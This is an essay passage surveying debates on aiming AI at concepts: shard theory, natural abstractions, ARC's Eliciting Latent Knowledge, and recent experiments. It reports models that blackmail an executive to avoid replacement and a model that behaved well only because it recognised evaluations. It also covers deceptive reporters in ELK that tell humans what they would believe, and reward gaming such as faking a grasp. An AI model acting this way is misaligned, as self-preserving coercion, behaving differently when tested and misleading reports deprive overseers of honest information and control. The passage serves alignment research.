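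Soares replied in October 2022 that training that is only about diamonds would produce a robot that walks towards diamonds and never learns to think. He argued that training that required thought would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world and using memory efficiently. Even the part of the agent that seemed to care about diamonds might instead care about glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond.

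Soares worried mainly about what would happen to this mixture once the agent began to reflect on it. Many people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but might still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant strangers or less about people in general. The outcome depends on how they go about resolving the inconsistency, not just on which feeling is stronger today.

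Turner answered that his harder tasks do require thinking, and that he expects other shards to form alongside the diamond one. If the diamond shard is strong when the agent settles on its final goals, the agent will reject any goals that it expects to yield few diamonds. This is a good argument for an agent that already cares mainly about diamonds, but Soares doubts that training would produce one, and Turner acknowledged that the general worry remained. They also disagreed about the purpose of the exercise. Soares wanted to learn how to aim a mind at one simple thing with certainty, while Turner thinks that a pure diamond maximizer is an unnatural target and that MIRI chose the wrong problem.

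Wentworth thought most parts of Turner's story were right, but he objected that the people giving the rewards would make mistakes. A network that learned the pattern in those mistakes would earn more reward than one that learned the intended concept. He recalled a simulated robot that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it looked to people as if it had grasped it. Turner replied that the network would have a concept of diamond well before it had seen anyone handing out rewards. But as Wentworth pointed out, it wouldn't need to understand the whole process to pick up one simple, regular error. Careful trainers could perhaps avoid such errors with diamonds, but avoiding them would be much harder with human values.

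Turner lists a catastrophic ontological shift among his open questions. An agent might begin by believing that it is a robot with a body, and later discover that it is a program running across many servers. It is unclear whether a desire to be near diamonds would still work. The concept of diamond hasn't changed, but "near" no longer has an obvious meaning, because it depends on where the agent is. So a goal can fail when a reflective concept in it fails, even if the natural concept survives.

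The first mechanism also depends on how networks learn. A commenter on Turner's story suggested that very large networks, which change by tiny steps, may strengthen every concept that would have helped, not just the one learned first. If so, an early concept of diamond would have no special protection against a competing concept learned later. The Pythia language models are another reason not to rely too heavily on this mechanism, because their features kept changing after their accuracy had levelled off.

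### Looking for a translation without assuming convergence

Paul Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), plans for the possibility that machines and people don't share concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, or its forecast of the footage would be wrong.

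The task is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from whatever the predictor represents. People can only supply answers for cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit all of those:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person only distinguishes "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these it falls under.
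- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that.

They give the same answers unless the footage is misleading, which is the case that matters. The direct translator resembles de Blanc's map φ because it maps states of the better model back to the model in which people stated their goal.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, the direct translator should be fairly short, so rewarding simple reporters might be enough to find it. ARC doesn't rely on this. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set the rules for ARC's contest, required solutions to handle "arbitrarily severe" mismatches, where translation could be far more complicated than simulating a person. Entrants also had to allow for tampering that no later test would reveal. When the contest ran in early 2022, ARC had a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of.

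One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could pass by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers that a person would find consistent with the footage.

ARC assumes that both models reflect the same underlying reality and that some translation between them exists, which is a weaker assumption than Wentworth's. But it can still fail. If someone's values are about ghosts, as in Demski's example, even a perfect reporter couldn't tell them how happy the ghosts are, because ghosts don't exist.

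The vault also avoids much of the aiming problem. A program outside the network chooses actions by scoring forecasts, so people can change its goal by including the reporter's answers in the score. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to quite narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function. This advantage depends on keeping the AI's planning outside the network. Soares doubts that the reporter would keep up with the AI, and he had this plan in mind when he described brain scans that stop working once a species invents abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would itself be a powerful system, and someone would have to aim it at honest reporting.

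### Knowing a rule without following it

Experiments on current language models can partly test whether a model that represents a norm also obeys it. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him, some after noting in their written reasoning that this was unethical. An explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it.

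The researchers deliberately left the models few good options, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a network represents. Still, these failures are hard to blame on a missing concept, because the models could describe the norm and apply it correctly to their own case, and they broke it anyway. The instruction clearly had some influence, so the gap between representing a norm and pursuing it is a matter of degree.

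Tests can also make a model look better aimed than it is. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with being tested, the model misbehaved more often. It still had all its knowledge of right and wrong, but its good behaviour had depended partly on its concept of being tested. Checking that the right norms were present could not have revealed this.

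Editing a concept can have broad effects too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had learned to give bad answers on one narrow subject and became malicious on unrelated ones. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that responds most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the altered models behave better.

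This supports part of Wentworth's plan, because an edit to one internal feature changed behaviour across many subjects. However, the feature seems closer to a character the model plays than to a goal it plans towards. The experiment also tested answers to questions. It did not test whether an edited aim would survive further learning, which is more important for an ontological crisis.

### Whether aiming is part of the same problem

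Soares calls identifying a concept only step one. In his 2022 review, he argues that interpretability would solve the hard problem only if its tools kept working on an advanced AI's difficult concepts, the AI's design happened to be easy to aim at a goal, and people understood the AI well enough to aim it. Natural abstraction would mostly help with the first condition. MIRI's diamond problem includes all three, so on this view solving ontology identification would leave much of the diamond problem unsolved.

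Wentworth also separates finding a concept from aiming the agent at it, since his plan assumes shared concepts and a retargetable search process independently. ARC describes its problem as closely related to ontology identification, but it asks only for honest answers and leaves an outside planner to act on them. By contrast, in Turner's story the same rewards that make the agent value diamonds also protect its concept of them, so no one has to find the concept first and then aim the agent at it.

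Soares and Wentworth seem right when a programmer is working on a fixed model. The separation is harder to maintain for an agent that revises its own model. When such an agent discovers nuclei, a shared concept lets it attach its goal to the ones with six protons, but it has a reason to do this only if it already cares about diamonds. An agent whose training had left it caring about sparkling stones would have just as good a reason to carry that goal into its new model.
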